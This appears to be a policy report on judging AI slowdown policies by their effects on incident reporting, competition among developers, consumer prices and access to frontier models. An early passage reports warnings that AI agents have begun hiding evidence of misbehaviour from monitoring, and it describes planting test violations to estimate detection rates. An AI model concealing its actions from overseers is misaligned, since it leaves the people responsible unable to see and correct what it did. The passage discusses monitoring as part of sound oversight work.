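Written reports are easy to game too. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and has a separate policy of its own.

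Incident counts can mislead in either direction. If the true number of incidents falls from 100 to 50 while the share that staff detect rises from 20% to 60%, the reported number rises from 20 to 30. The policy would look like a failure even though it had halved incidents. Reports could also fall because agents have become better at hiding what they did. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as a critical part of a company's security.

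A checker can estimate the detection rate by secretly planting harmless violations in the developer's systems. If staff find 30 of 50 planted violations, they probably detect about 60% of similar real ones, so 30 reports of real violations would suggest about 50 in total. The estimated total will be too low if real agents hide their actions better than the checker hid the planted violations.

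## Effects on new entrants and smaller developers

A policy can pass all these checks and still leave customers with fewer developers to choose from. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* includes warnings of this from smaller companies. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which builds open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He thinks its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and expects that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto developer Cohere, says a blanket slowdown arranged privately between companies would lock in the advantage of the few with the most compute, capital and distribution. Perplexity, an AI search company, is suspicious of any company that asks for rules protecting its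 own market position.

All of them have a stake in the outcome. Bellamy's institute and Cohere compete with the leaders, and Perplexity competes with them and buys their models. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, does not sell AI, but he has long favoured strict antitrust enforcement and fears that small companies shut out of the market would have to sell themselves to a leader or close. On the other side, Amodei runs a company that raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, according to UA.News. Whether the smaller companies are right depends mostly on who has to slow down.

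### A six-month gap and a three-month halt

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, both improve at the same speed, and a policy pauses work on capabilities for three months. If everyone stops, the gap stays at six months. If only the leader stops, the follower makes three months of progress and the gap falls to three months. But if half the follower's progress came from imitating new frontier models, it advances by only a month and a half, and the gap falls to four and a half months.

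More generally, when only the leader halts, a gap of g months becomes

g − h × (1 − k)

where h is the length of the halt in months and k is the share of the follower's progress that depends on new frontier models.

The gap between the leader and the follower is measured here in months of progress at the normal speed. If every company halts for three months, a follower that was six months behind will have a model that matches one the leader had nine months earlier. An evaluator who used calendar time would conclude that the policy had widened the gap by half, even though neither company's models had changed.

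A short halt might help the follower more than the four-and-a-half-month figure suggests. A company six months behind has not yet learned everything it can from the leader's existing models, so it could keep imitating them for a while. But if the leader is normally ahead because it has more compute, it will probably pull away again once it restarts. An evaluator should measure the gap when the halt ends and again a year later.

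A halt for every developer could still hurt followers, as Bellamy fears, by giving them fewer chances to overtake the leader. If each new generation of models gave a follower a 10% chance of overtaking, its chance of doing so at least once in a year would be 34% with four generations and 27% with three. Followers may also be less able to afford a halt. A start-up with a year's cash and little revenue would use up a quarter of that cash during a three-month halt, while the leader kept selling its existing models.

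The gap might also have grown without the policy. Suppose AI's help with research lets the leader improve one and a half times as fast as the follower. A six-month gap then grows to 12 months over a year. If both stop for the first three months of that year, the gap grows only to 10.5 months, so the follower loses less ground than it would have without the halt.

Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier vary. Epoch put the average at about three months in October 2025, while Bellamy estimates that his own institute's model is six months behind. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan article, gives four months for Meta's open models without citing a source. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest open models, trail by about seven months. Chinese developers have trailed American ones since 2023, which suggests that a follower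 can keep pace for years without catching up. This weakens Townhall's claim that the gap will close by itself unless the US government keeps it open.

### The four kinds of policy

| Policy | If it binds only the leaders | If it binds every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Followers gain slightly with each generation | The gap changes little |
| Compute cap | The gap narrows | The result depends on how regulators set each developer's limit |
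| Safeguard condition | Followers can catch up and may overtake | Followers can catch up as far as the threshold, then need safeguards too |
| Release hold | Customers see a smaller gap, but the internal gap may grow | Followers also lose sales, and have less cash to cover the loss |

On the earlier assumptions, a 90-day waiting period delays the leader by about 14 days per generation. If half the follower's progress depends on imitation, the follower gains about a week on the leader. It could gain more because Amodei would let companies sell a new model during the wait, so a rival might use the model for capability research before the model's developer could. The developer could forbid this in its terms of service, and an evaluator should check whether it did. A waiting period slows the follower little, since its own newest model is probably no better than those it can already buy.

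A fixed cap on compute restricts only developers who would otherwise exceed it. If regulators made everyone cut compute by half, the gap between leaders and smaller developers would stay about the same, because the cut would set each developer back by about the same amount. Basing each company's allowance on its past use would be the worst design for newcomers, because a company that trained nothing last year would get nothing. Even a fixed cap would limit competition, since a rich newcomer could no longer reach the frontier by outspending the leaders.

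Under a safeguard condition, the leader may have to wait at the threshold until its safeguards are ready. If that takes more than six months, the follower can catch up, and customers could choose between similar models. Developers of open-weight models might be unable to pass the threshold, because a company can run monitors and filters on its own servers but not on copies that other people run. If the law accepted only safeguards that run on the developer's servers, it would in effect ban releasing open weights above the threshold. Amodei says he wants rules that allow open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

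A release hold can help a follower win customers even as the follower falls further behind technically. Suppose only the leader must hold its models back for three months, and the follower again advances by a month and a half. The leader keeps improving internally, so its technical lead grows from six months to seven and a half, but its best model on sale is only four and a half months ahead. Even the commercial benefit to followers may be small. ChinaTalk expects that the leading American companies would lose revenue during a delay, but that it would not necessarily go to Chinese rivals.

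If the hold also covered followers, delays at the testing agency would affect them. Sacks warns that models would wait in long queues for approval. A large company could sell its other models while it waited, but a start-up might have nothing else to sell.

### Fixed costs and the evidence from data protection law

Anthropic's proposed federal framework includes several fixed costs, which a company pays whatever its size. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists a published safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, reports of serious security incidents within 15 days and at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that developers should secure their whole development environment and regularly test its defences. Other costs grow with the business. OpenAI's monitors add about 20% to the compute for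 the work they cover, so similar monitors would cost a small company less than a large one.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that onerous rules would strangle new companies. It also claims, without naming a source, that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue, based on the $65 billion annual rate Kahn cites for the summer, but 40% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million. A smaller company would presumably buy a cheaper review, and METR charges nothing, so the example is better evidence that a fixed cost weighs more on smaller companies than of how much evaluation has to cost.

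Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though large chains find it easier to comply with food and labour rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Few companies can afford such training, and some of them might drop out if the cost rose.

The best evidence on how compliance costs affect competition among technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began enforcing in May 2018. It applied to almost all companies, large or small, and limited how they could use personal data.

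In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to exit, and that entry by new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The result relies heavily on timing, so other changes to the store in those months could account for some of it.

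In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among the remaining suppliers rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018, supplier use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, though concentration remained higher in advertising.

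Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in similar companies in the United States. In an early version of their study, from 2018, they estimated that, relative to the American trend, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6%. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, though, the comparison counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

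AI regulators shouldn't expect effects of the same size as the GDPR's. A lone programmer can build an app, so a modest legal bill may make it not worth keeping, but the same bill hardly matters to a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Most AI start-ups don't train frontier models, so a frontier law might not apply to them. The GDPR also made data harder to use, which a slowdown need not do.

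Customers' reactions may carry over to AI. Websites may have dropped small suppliers partly because they trusted large ones to comply. Hospitals and banks could prefer AI developers whose safeguards a well-known evaluator had checked, even if the law exempted smaller developers. Concentration also rose and then fell during 2018, which suggests that a policy's first few months can be a poor guide to its effects.

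### Size thresholds

Lawmakers can spare small companies by applying rules only to developers above a certain size. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of $100 million in compute spending, but the final version uses a revenue threshold like California's.

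Townhall argues that a federal approval process tied to model size would favour Anthropic because it could satisfy the process and start-ups could not. But a start-up whose models fell below the limit would not need approval until it grew enough to challenge the leaders, so an evaluator should look closely at companies just below the limit.

A size threshold can discourage firms from growing past it. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many French firms had just under 50 employees, the number at which labour laws impose extra duties. If AI developers started to report revenue just below $500 million, or to train models with just under 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would probably be holding back some of the companies it was meant to exempt.

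A compute threshold can also become outdated. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and the law will start to cover much smaller companies. It may still miss dangerous models that need little compute because their developers distilled them from stronger ones. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024, he argued that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

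Revenue is easier to check but can be a poor guide to capability. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 without a product. A revenue threshold would have exempted it from the heaviest duties no matter how capable its models were. The threshold could also impose those duties on a large manufacturer training its first model, because its other sales would count.

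Thresholds based on measured capability would track risk more closely, but a small developer might have to pay for expensive tests to prove it was exempt. Government testers could run these tests for free, and lawmakers could phase in the other duties as companies grew.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, complains instead that the leading companies want regulation for their own benefit. According to Kahn, Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. In a September post, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought they should, but to stop asking for a cartel or for evaluators to police the competitors behind them. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him as writing that if they refused, "this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

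Sacks has interests of his own, since he co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, and co-chairs the science council of a president who opposes a slowdown. But he is right, on the arithmetic above, that followers would gain more if only the leaders slowed down than if a law bound everyone. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. As evidence, he says that many rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs.

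Alex Tabarrok, an academic economist, doubts the charge of regulatory capture because real capture usually happens out of public view. He is a long-standing critic of drug regulation, so he has no general liking for regulators. But UA.News reports that in October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and that one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise it. This weakens Tabarrok's argument because it shows that some of the lobbying was private, though it also shows how quickly public criticism could force a change.

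Tabarrok's colleague Tyler Cowen, whom Anthropic appointed to a council of outside economic advisers in 2025, agrees that the standard account does not apply. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026), he argues that the heads of the leading companies sincerely believe the world would be safer if their own company won, so their altruistic and selfish motives coincide. He advises watching their spending on compute, which was still rising while they talked of slowing down. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture" for the opposite reason, arguing that big business originated these rules and does not need to capture them.

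Motives are hard to prove, and sincere people can support a rule that protects a large company. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI safety. In the original story, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same law because it removed their legal competitors.

Engstrom (2013), a legal scholar, points out that a claim of capture requires some idea of what a rule in the public interest would have looked like. An agency could write down such a rule before the policy starts. For a compute cap, the agency might specify that allowances would not depend on past use, that fees would rise with revenue and that no developer would help to choose its own evaluator. If the final law differed, someone assessing the policy could find out who asked for each change and who gained from it.

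The comparison should also allow for rules that are too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation with the wrong priorities. A company that gets a useful safeguard removed from a bill may have captured the policy as much as one that gets a rival shut out.

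Regulatory capture is easier when an agency decides who may enter a market. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Licensing frontier developers could similarly keep out new entrants if existing developers influenced the decisions.

Companies that fund a regulator may also gain an influence over its tests that newcomers lack. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would get most of its money from industry and develop its first tests in consultation with frontier companies. His model for it was FINRA, through which American brokerages regulate themselves. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* criticises FINRA, citing a study by the law professor Andrew Tuch of its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. Tuch found that FINRA had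 sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or registered share offering. He considered the system a failure, though so few sanctions could reflect good behaviour rather than lax enforcement.

### Measuring competition

To judge who was right, an evaluator needs the same measures from before and after the policy, preferably over at least two years on each side.

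| Measure | Definition | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Developers near the frontier | Number whose best model is within seven index points of the leader, or six months' progress at 14 points a year | Leaders may have stronger models they have not released |
| Market shares | Each developer's share of spending, separately for uses such as coding and customer service | Sales figures miss open models that customers run themselves |
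| Funding | Total and median amounts raised, excluding the leaders | A few huge deals can hide a fall elsewhere |
| Entry | New companies that train a model above a set capability | Companies may announce models they never finish |
| Exit | Companies that stop training their own models | Many survive by reselling someone else's |
| Acquisitions | Purchases of developers, and deals to hire most of their staff | Some deals transfer a team without a formal purchase |

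Microsoft's 2024 agreement with the start-up Inflection shows why evaluators should count hiring deals. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology, but the start-up continued to exist.

Economists often summarise market shares by squaring each one and adding the results, which gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If five developers have 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the market, the index is 2,850. If the largest then buys the developer with 10%, the index rises to 3,650. The number of developers near the frontier might not change if the acquired developer was well behind, so an evaluator should report both that number and the index.

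Neither measure shows what caused a change. Even without a slowdown policy, small developers could disappear because they cannot get chips or because investors lose interest in AI. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse like those in railway history could let dominant companies absorb their rivals.

Rental prices for chips help separate these causes. If followers train less while rents rise, they probably face a chip shortage. If rents are falling, weak demand is more likely, either because investors have withdrawn or the policy has made training less attractive. A compute cap could also lower rents by making the leaders give up chips, which would help followers.

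An evaluator can separate the policy's effect from a general fall in investment by comparing developers covered by the policy with other AI companies. For example, funding for covered followers might fall from $10 billion to $6 billion, while funding for start-ups that only build applications falls from $20 billion to $16 billion. If funding for both groups would have fallen by the same 20% without the policy, the followers would have raised $8 billion, so the policy cost them $2 billion. But if $1 billion of the start-ups' funding came from investors whom the policy scared away from followers, the start-ups would have raised only $15 billion without it, a 25% fall. The same fall would have left the followers with $7.5 billion, so the policy would have cost them $1.5 billion.

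There are so few developers that one company's bad decision could account for most of the difference. An evaluator should therefore ask companies that leave, and investors who turn them down, for their reasons at the time, and compare the answers with financing documents and chip contracts. If a start-up cancelled its chip order before lawmakers proposed the policy, its exit should not count against the policy, even if its founders later blame the slowdown.

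## Effects on consumer prices

A slowdown could cost consumers money even if the same companies kept competing, because AI was getting cheaper quickly before anyone proposed one. If the slowdown stopped prices from falling, consumers would pay more than they otherwise would have, even though their bills didn't rise. An evaluator therefore has to compare actual prices with the prices expected without a slowdown.

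### Why list prices mislead

Suppose a $20 monthly subscription allows 100 attempts at a task and the model succeeds in half of them, so each completed task costs the subscriber 40 cents. If the company switches to a model that succeeds 80% of the time, the cost falls to 25 cents. If it then halves the number of attempts, the cost doubles to 50 cents. The advertised price is $20 in all three cases. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* observes that subscribers may feel their credits buy less as new frontier models arrive, even while a fixed level of performance gets cheaper.

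Businesses that build on a model usually pay per token, and those prices may not reflect improvements either. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) lists both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The price of an existing model can also rise. The rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash roughly doubled during the research for *Scout Before You Route* (2026). Different providers also charged from 17 to 60 cents per million output tokens for the same open model, so an evaluator has to record prices from the same seller each time.

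### Adjusting for quality

The simplest quality-adjusted price is the lowest price per token among models that reach a given test score. Analysts often average input and output prices with weights of three to one, which gives $11.25 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure is misleading if one model uses many more tokens than another to answer the same question. Analysts can correct for this by multiplying each model's prices by the tokens it uses on the whole test, which gives the price of reaching that score.

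Consumers care most about the price of a completed task. If a user retries until the model succeeds, that price is

(N_in × p_in + N_out × p_out + c) / s

The average cost of a completed task is the cost of the tokens used in each attempt plus the cost of checking it, divided by the chance of success. Take a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's prices that uses 40,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Without checking, a completed task costs $1. A successor at the same prices that needs only 6,000 output tokens and succeeds 80% of the time lowers this to about 48 cents. If each check takes $1 worth of the user's time, the cost falls by a smaller percentage, from $3 to about $1.73.

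The cost of a task also depends on how an application uses a model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents on data analysis, where one run cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a model from the Chinese GLM series. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models, even though list prices stayed the same. An evaluator should therefore fix the tasks and how the models work on them before a policy starts.

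### How fast prices have fallen

For its per-token estimate, Epoch AI chose a test score, listed each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model, and fitted an exponential trend to those prices. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 outscored it on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for 12 cents per million. Across six tests, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The median was 200 when Epoch used only data since January 2024. Epoch left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they use so many more tokens.

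In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2025) measured the cost of running a whole test. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and looked at models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond and 12 a year on competition mathematics, and they summarise the yearly fall as a factor of 5 to 10. The central estimate for a coding test was similar, but the data were too sparse to rule out no fall.

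They say their figures differ from Epoch's because they counted tokens, started later and included more models. Epoch had already checked whether the number of tokens mattered and found that the cost of running its tests had fallen about as fast as the price per token. But its price trends excluded the reasoning models for which token use matters most.

A newer Epoch estimate is close to the top of the MIT range. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, with Luke Emberson) finds that, on five tests in mathematics, science and games, the lowest price of reaching a given score has fallen 47% each quarter since 2023, or 13-fold each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives an example. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6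 Luna matched it for far less. If developers trained their models to do well on popular tests, the estimate exaggerates how much cheaper useful work has become.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall by estimating the following relation for all the models on sale:

ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ_t

The value δ_t is a hedonic index, meaning that it tracks the price of a fixed level of capability from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, it fell about 40% a year, or between 29% and 59% under other reasonable treatments of the data. A simpler index that followed the price of each existing model fell only 7% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the simpler method for software, so official inflation figures would probably miss most of a slowdown's effect on AI prices.

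The estimates differ partly because the methods describe different users. Someone who switches to the cheapest adequate model every month may see prices fall as fast as Roodman estimates, while someone who stays with one model may see almost no fall. But even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only 37% to 57% a year, so the choice of tests and months must matter too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also finds slower falls, with token prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

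Nobody has a reliable estimate of how the price of a completed task has changed over time. Zhu published an estimate in August 2026 and withdrew it in November. The revised estimates range from a fall of 38% a year to a rise of 120% a year, depending on the period measured, and all are compatible with no change. The main problem is that Zhu had token counts from only one point in time, in the summer of 2026, and had to assume each model used the same number of tokens in earlier months.

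### The cost of a six-week freeze

To get an upper bound, suppose a policy stopped quality-adjusted prices from falling for w weeks. If they would otherwise have fallen by a factor of F each year, consumers would end the period paying

F^(w/52)

times the baseline price. For six weeks, the estimates imply the following.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Extra cost after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | 50 times | 57% |
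| Roodman, cheapest way to reach a score | 13 times | 34% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of a benchmark level | 5 to 10 times | 20 to 30% |
| Zhu, price per token at constant capability | 1.7 times | 6% |
| Du, price per token by tier | 1.6 to 1.9 times | 5 to 8% |

If prices fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $1 at the start of a six-week freeze would cost 77 cents by the end if there were no freeze. With the freeze, consumers would still be paying $1, which is 30% more than in the baseline, and they would pay about 15% more on average over the six weeks. If prices then resumed falling at the old rate, they would stay six weeks behind the baseline, but the gap in dollars would shrink. A year after the freeze began, the task would cost 13 cents instead of 10.

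Buyers of the newest capabilities would lose more from a freeze. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch's finding that costs fall by about 66% a quarter when a capability is new and by 32% a quarter after two years. With a six-week freeze, buyers of a new capability would therefore pay about 65% more than in the baseline, and buyers of a two-year-old one about 19% more.

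### How a slowdown would change prices

The real effect is probably well below these figures because most of the causes of falling prices would continue. Gundlach and colleagues separate three of these causes: cheaper hardware, growing competition and better algorithms. They take the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, from earlier research. They assume that sellers of open models have little room to cut their profit margins, because anyone can offer an open model. Prices fall faster among all models than among open ones, which they treat as a sign of growing competition. They attribute the remaining fall to better algorithms.

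On their GPQA Diamond figures, a complete six-week freeze would raise prices 21% above the baseline. Lost progress in algorithms accounts for about 14%, hardware for 4% and competition for 2%. On the mathematics test, competition accounts for 11%. This difference shows that the split is uncertain, but the figures suggest that a policy that only weakened competition would have a fairly small effect on prices over six weeks.

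None of the four kinds of policy would stop chipmakers from improving their hardware or engineers from finding cheaper ways to provide existing capabilities. Developers who can't compete on capability might also put more effort into cutting costs. They would have fewer new models to distil into small, cheap ones, although the large models that provide existing capabilities are already available to distil. Prices for capabilities that don't exist yet would start falling later.

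A slowdown could also let the leading developer charge high prices for longer. Epoch suggests that new capabilities are expensive at first partly because they are scarce. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that customers have little reason to stay loyal when something better and cheaper may appear within weeks. If rivals took longer to catch up, the leader would face less pressure to cut prices. NPR reports that four consumers have sued over an alleged agreement to slow down, claiming that their paid subscriptions will improve more slowly.

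Open models limit how much sellers can charge. They dominated the cheap and middle parts of the market in the MIT data, while closed models had the best scores. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes an irregular drop in prices around May 2024 and suggests that cheap open models forced developers to charge less for their later closed ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that can run on a home graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Consumers who need only last year's capabilities could therefore avoid paying a developer if they have the hardware.

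Consumers would bear some of the cost of complying with a policy. If computing made up half of a company's price, and monitoring raised its computing costs by 20%, passing on the full increase would raise the price by 10%. With prices falling tenfold a year, that would cancel about two weeks of price declines. At Zhu's slower rate, it would cancel more than two months. Audit fees would have less effect on a large company's prices. A $100 million annual bill spread over 50 million subscribers is about 17 cents a month each.

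Computing power freed from training could push prices down. If a company used 60% of its chips for research and 40% to serve customers, and a compute cap made it move a quarter of the research chips to customers, it could serve 37.5% more requests. To sell the extra capacity, it would have to cut prices by about 27% if each 1% cut raised demand by 1%, or by about 15% if each 1% cut raised demand by 2%. The company might instead keep the price and relax its usage limits. This is quite likely when chips are scarce, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for them in May 2026 as still exceeding supply. A long cap could also lead companies to order fewer chips, so the extra capacity might not last.

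Consumers might spend less during a slowdown while getting worse value. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If developers delayed the next expensive model, customers who always buy the best might spend less, but they might have preferred to have the choice. Redwood Research attributes the rising cost per task to models taking on longer tasks, and estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person for tasks they complete half the time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly says that harder tasks often require more steps. For a customer whose alternative is to pay a person, a 34% price increase would raise the model's cost from 3% to 4% of the person's. Having no model that can do the task would cost that customer far more.

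### Which policies come closest to the bound

Zhu found that the price of capability falls mostly when new models go on sale, so a release hold on every developer and every new model would delay those price drops. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half the total fall. If a hold had kept all of September's new models off the market for six weeks, Zhu's price index would have been about 26% higher during that time. Much of September's drop came from two small models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. A hold on only the most capable models could exempt products like these and would cost consumers less.

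A hold could also affect prices later. If Chinese developers had to wait longer for new models to learn from, as ChinaTalk expects, cheap open versions of the newest capabilities would reach consumers later.

Under a safeguard condition, prices for models below the threshold could keep falling while consumers waited for models above it. The effect on prices would be larger if regulators did not allow open weights above the threshold, because providers could no longer compete to offer the same model. A compute cap would probably harm consumers less through prices at first, and might lower prices. The harm would grow if regulators also counted the training of small, efficient models towards the cap.

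A waiting period has the smallest upper bound on its price effect. Even if prices did not fall at all throughout the delays estimated earlier, the MIT estimates imply that consumers would pay only about 1% more after a 14-day wait and 6 to 9% more after a 90-day wait. These delays could add up over several generations of models.

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining should not directly affect prices until the postponed model would have gone on sale, so an evaluator who looked only at prices during those six weeks would miss any such effect. Other developers kept releasing models, so the delay did not stop new releases across the market.

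### Comparing prices before and after

As with funding, an evaluator can compare the products a policy covers with similar products it does not touch. Small models for translation or transcribing speech might serve as the comparison. Suppose the quality-adjusted price of a covered product falls from $1 to 80 cents in the six months after a policy starts, while the comparison product falls from $1 to 60 cents. The covered product is then 33% more expensive than it would have been if the two had fallen equally fast:

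0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33

But the covered product may have been falling more slowly already. If its price had fallen to 70% of its starting level in the previous six months, and the comparison's to 63%, the evaluator should divide by the earlier ratio:

(0.80 / 0.60) / (0.70 / 0.63) = 1.20

The estimated effect is then 20%. This calculation assumes that the earlier difference would have continued, so several earlier periods are better than one.

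Six months may also be too short to judge a slowdown's effect on prices. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. If a slowdown had begun that January, critics could have blamed it for the pause in price cuts. A change of data source can also mislead. Zhu's first version showed a large drop in August 2026, the only month with prices taken from live web pages instead of archived ones. Most of that drop came from the change of source. Among 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

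The policy can also change the prices of the comparison products. If a compute cap frees chips and makes transcription cheaper, covered products will look more expensive by comparison even if their prices haven't changed. A second comparison using products that need few AI chips, such as online storage, would help reveal this.

A chip shortage could also be mistaken for an effect of the policy. If chip costs make up 60% of the price of a frontier model but only 30% of the price of the comparison product, a 20% rise in chip costs might raise the two prices by 12% and 6%. The evaluator would then wrongly attribute a difference of nearly 6% to the policy. Correcting for this requires chip rental prices and an estimate of how much computing each product uses.

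Investors may be covering part of the cost of consumers' AI subscriptions. DSHR's Blog's *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025) quotes Ethan Ding's account of start-ups that assume consumers won't pay more than $20 a month, charge what the service costs them and give up profit to grow. Some companies may charge less than cost. If a subscription costs $25 to provide and sells for $20, ending the subsidy would raise the price by 25% without any change in technology. That increase would be an effect of the policy if investors withdrew because of a slowdown, but not if the company had already planned to end the subsidy. A subsidy could also hide an effect of the policy if the company absorbed its compliance costs to keep the price at $20, so an evaluator should ask for the cost of serving each subscriber as well as the price.

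## Effects on access to models

A low price doesn't help people who can't get the model. Access covers who can use a model, when they can start, which tasks it will do for them and on what terms. A bank's security team might get a new model in the first week and be allowed to use it to attack the bank's own systems. A student might get the same model four months later, without its hacking functions, and have to let the developer keep every conversation for 30 days. An evaluator who recorded only the launch date would miss most of these differences.

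### Why access can shrink while capabilities grow

A developer's models can keep improving while the public uses older ones, as Anthropic's did during METR's study. Developers may hold a model back because its safeguards are not ready, because rivals could distil it once it is on sale, or because scarce chips are worth more to the company's own researchers than to its customers. These reasons get stronger as models become more capable, so access may shrink most when progress is fastest.

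A given wait for new models puts users further behind when progress is faster. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, someone who waits four months for each model is about 4.7 points behind. At 27 points a year, they are 9 points behind.

Holding a model back keeps it from criminals, but it also means fewer outsiders can look for its faults. The model can still cause harm from inside the company, as OpenAI's prototype did at Hugging Face. The developer can also use the model to improve its own products before rivals can buy it. If the developer gives a few organisations early access, their customers get better protection than other people, who had no say in the choice.

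### Restrictions in 2026

The access lag is the time between a model's completion and when a given group can use it. Anthropic's Mythos models show how much it can vary. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June. In April, it gave selected organisations a version called Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

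OpenAI would give only a small group of testers GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI then halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. At the end of September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with limited initial access, Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

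Anthropic's latest pause on releasing frontier models began in the autumn. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson treats this pause as part of the six-week delay, but that delay applies to pretraining. The release pause has no set end date.

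| Case | Stated reason | Who had access | Access lag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | It could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any person | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more from June | Two months or less for the launch partners | Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws |
| Mythos-class models, February to June | Cyber safeguards were too weak | Anthropic and its Glasswing partners | About four months for the public | Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards |
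| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, September | "Critical" cyber capability | A small group of testers | Open-ended for the public | OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak |
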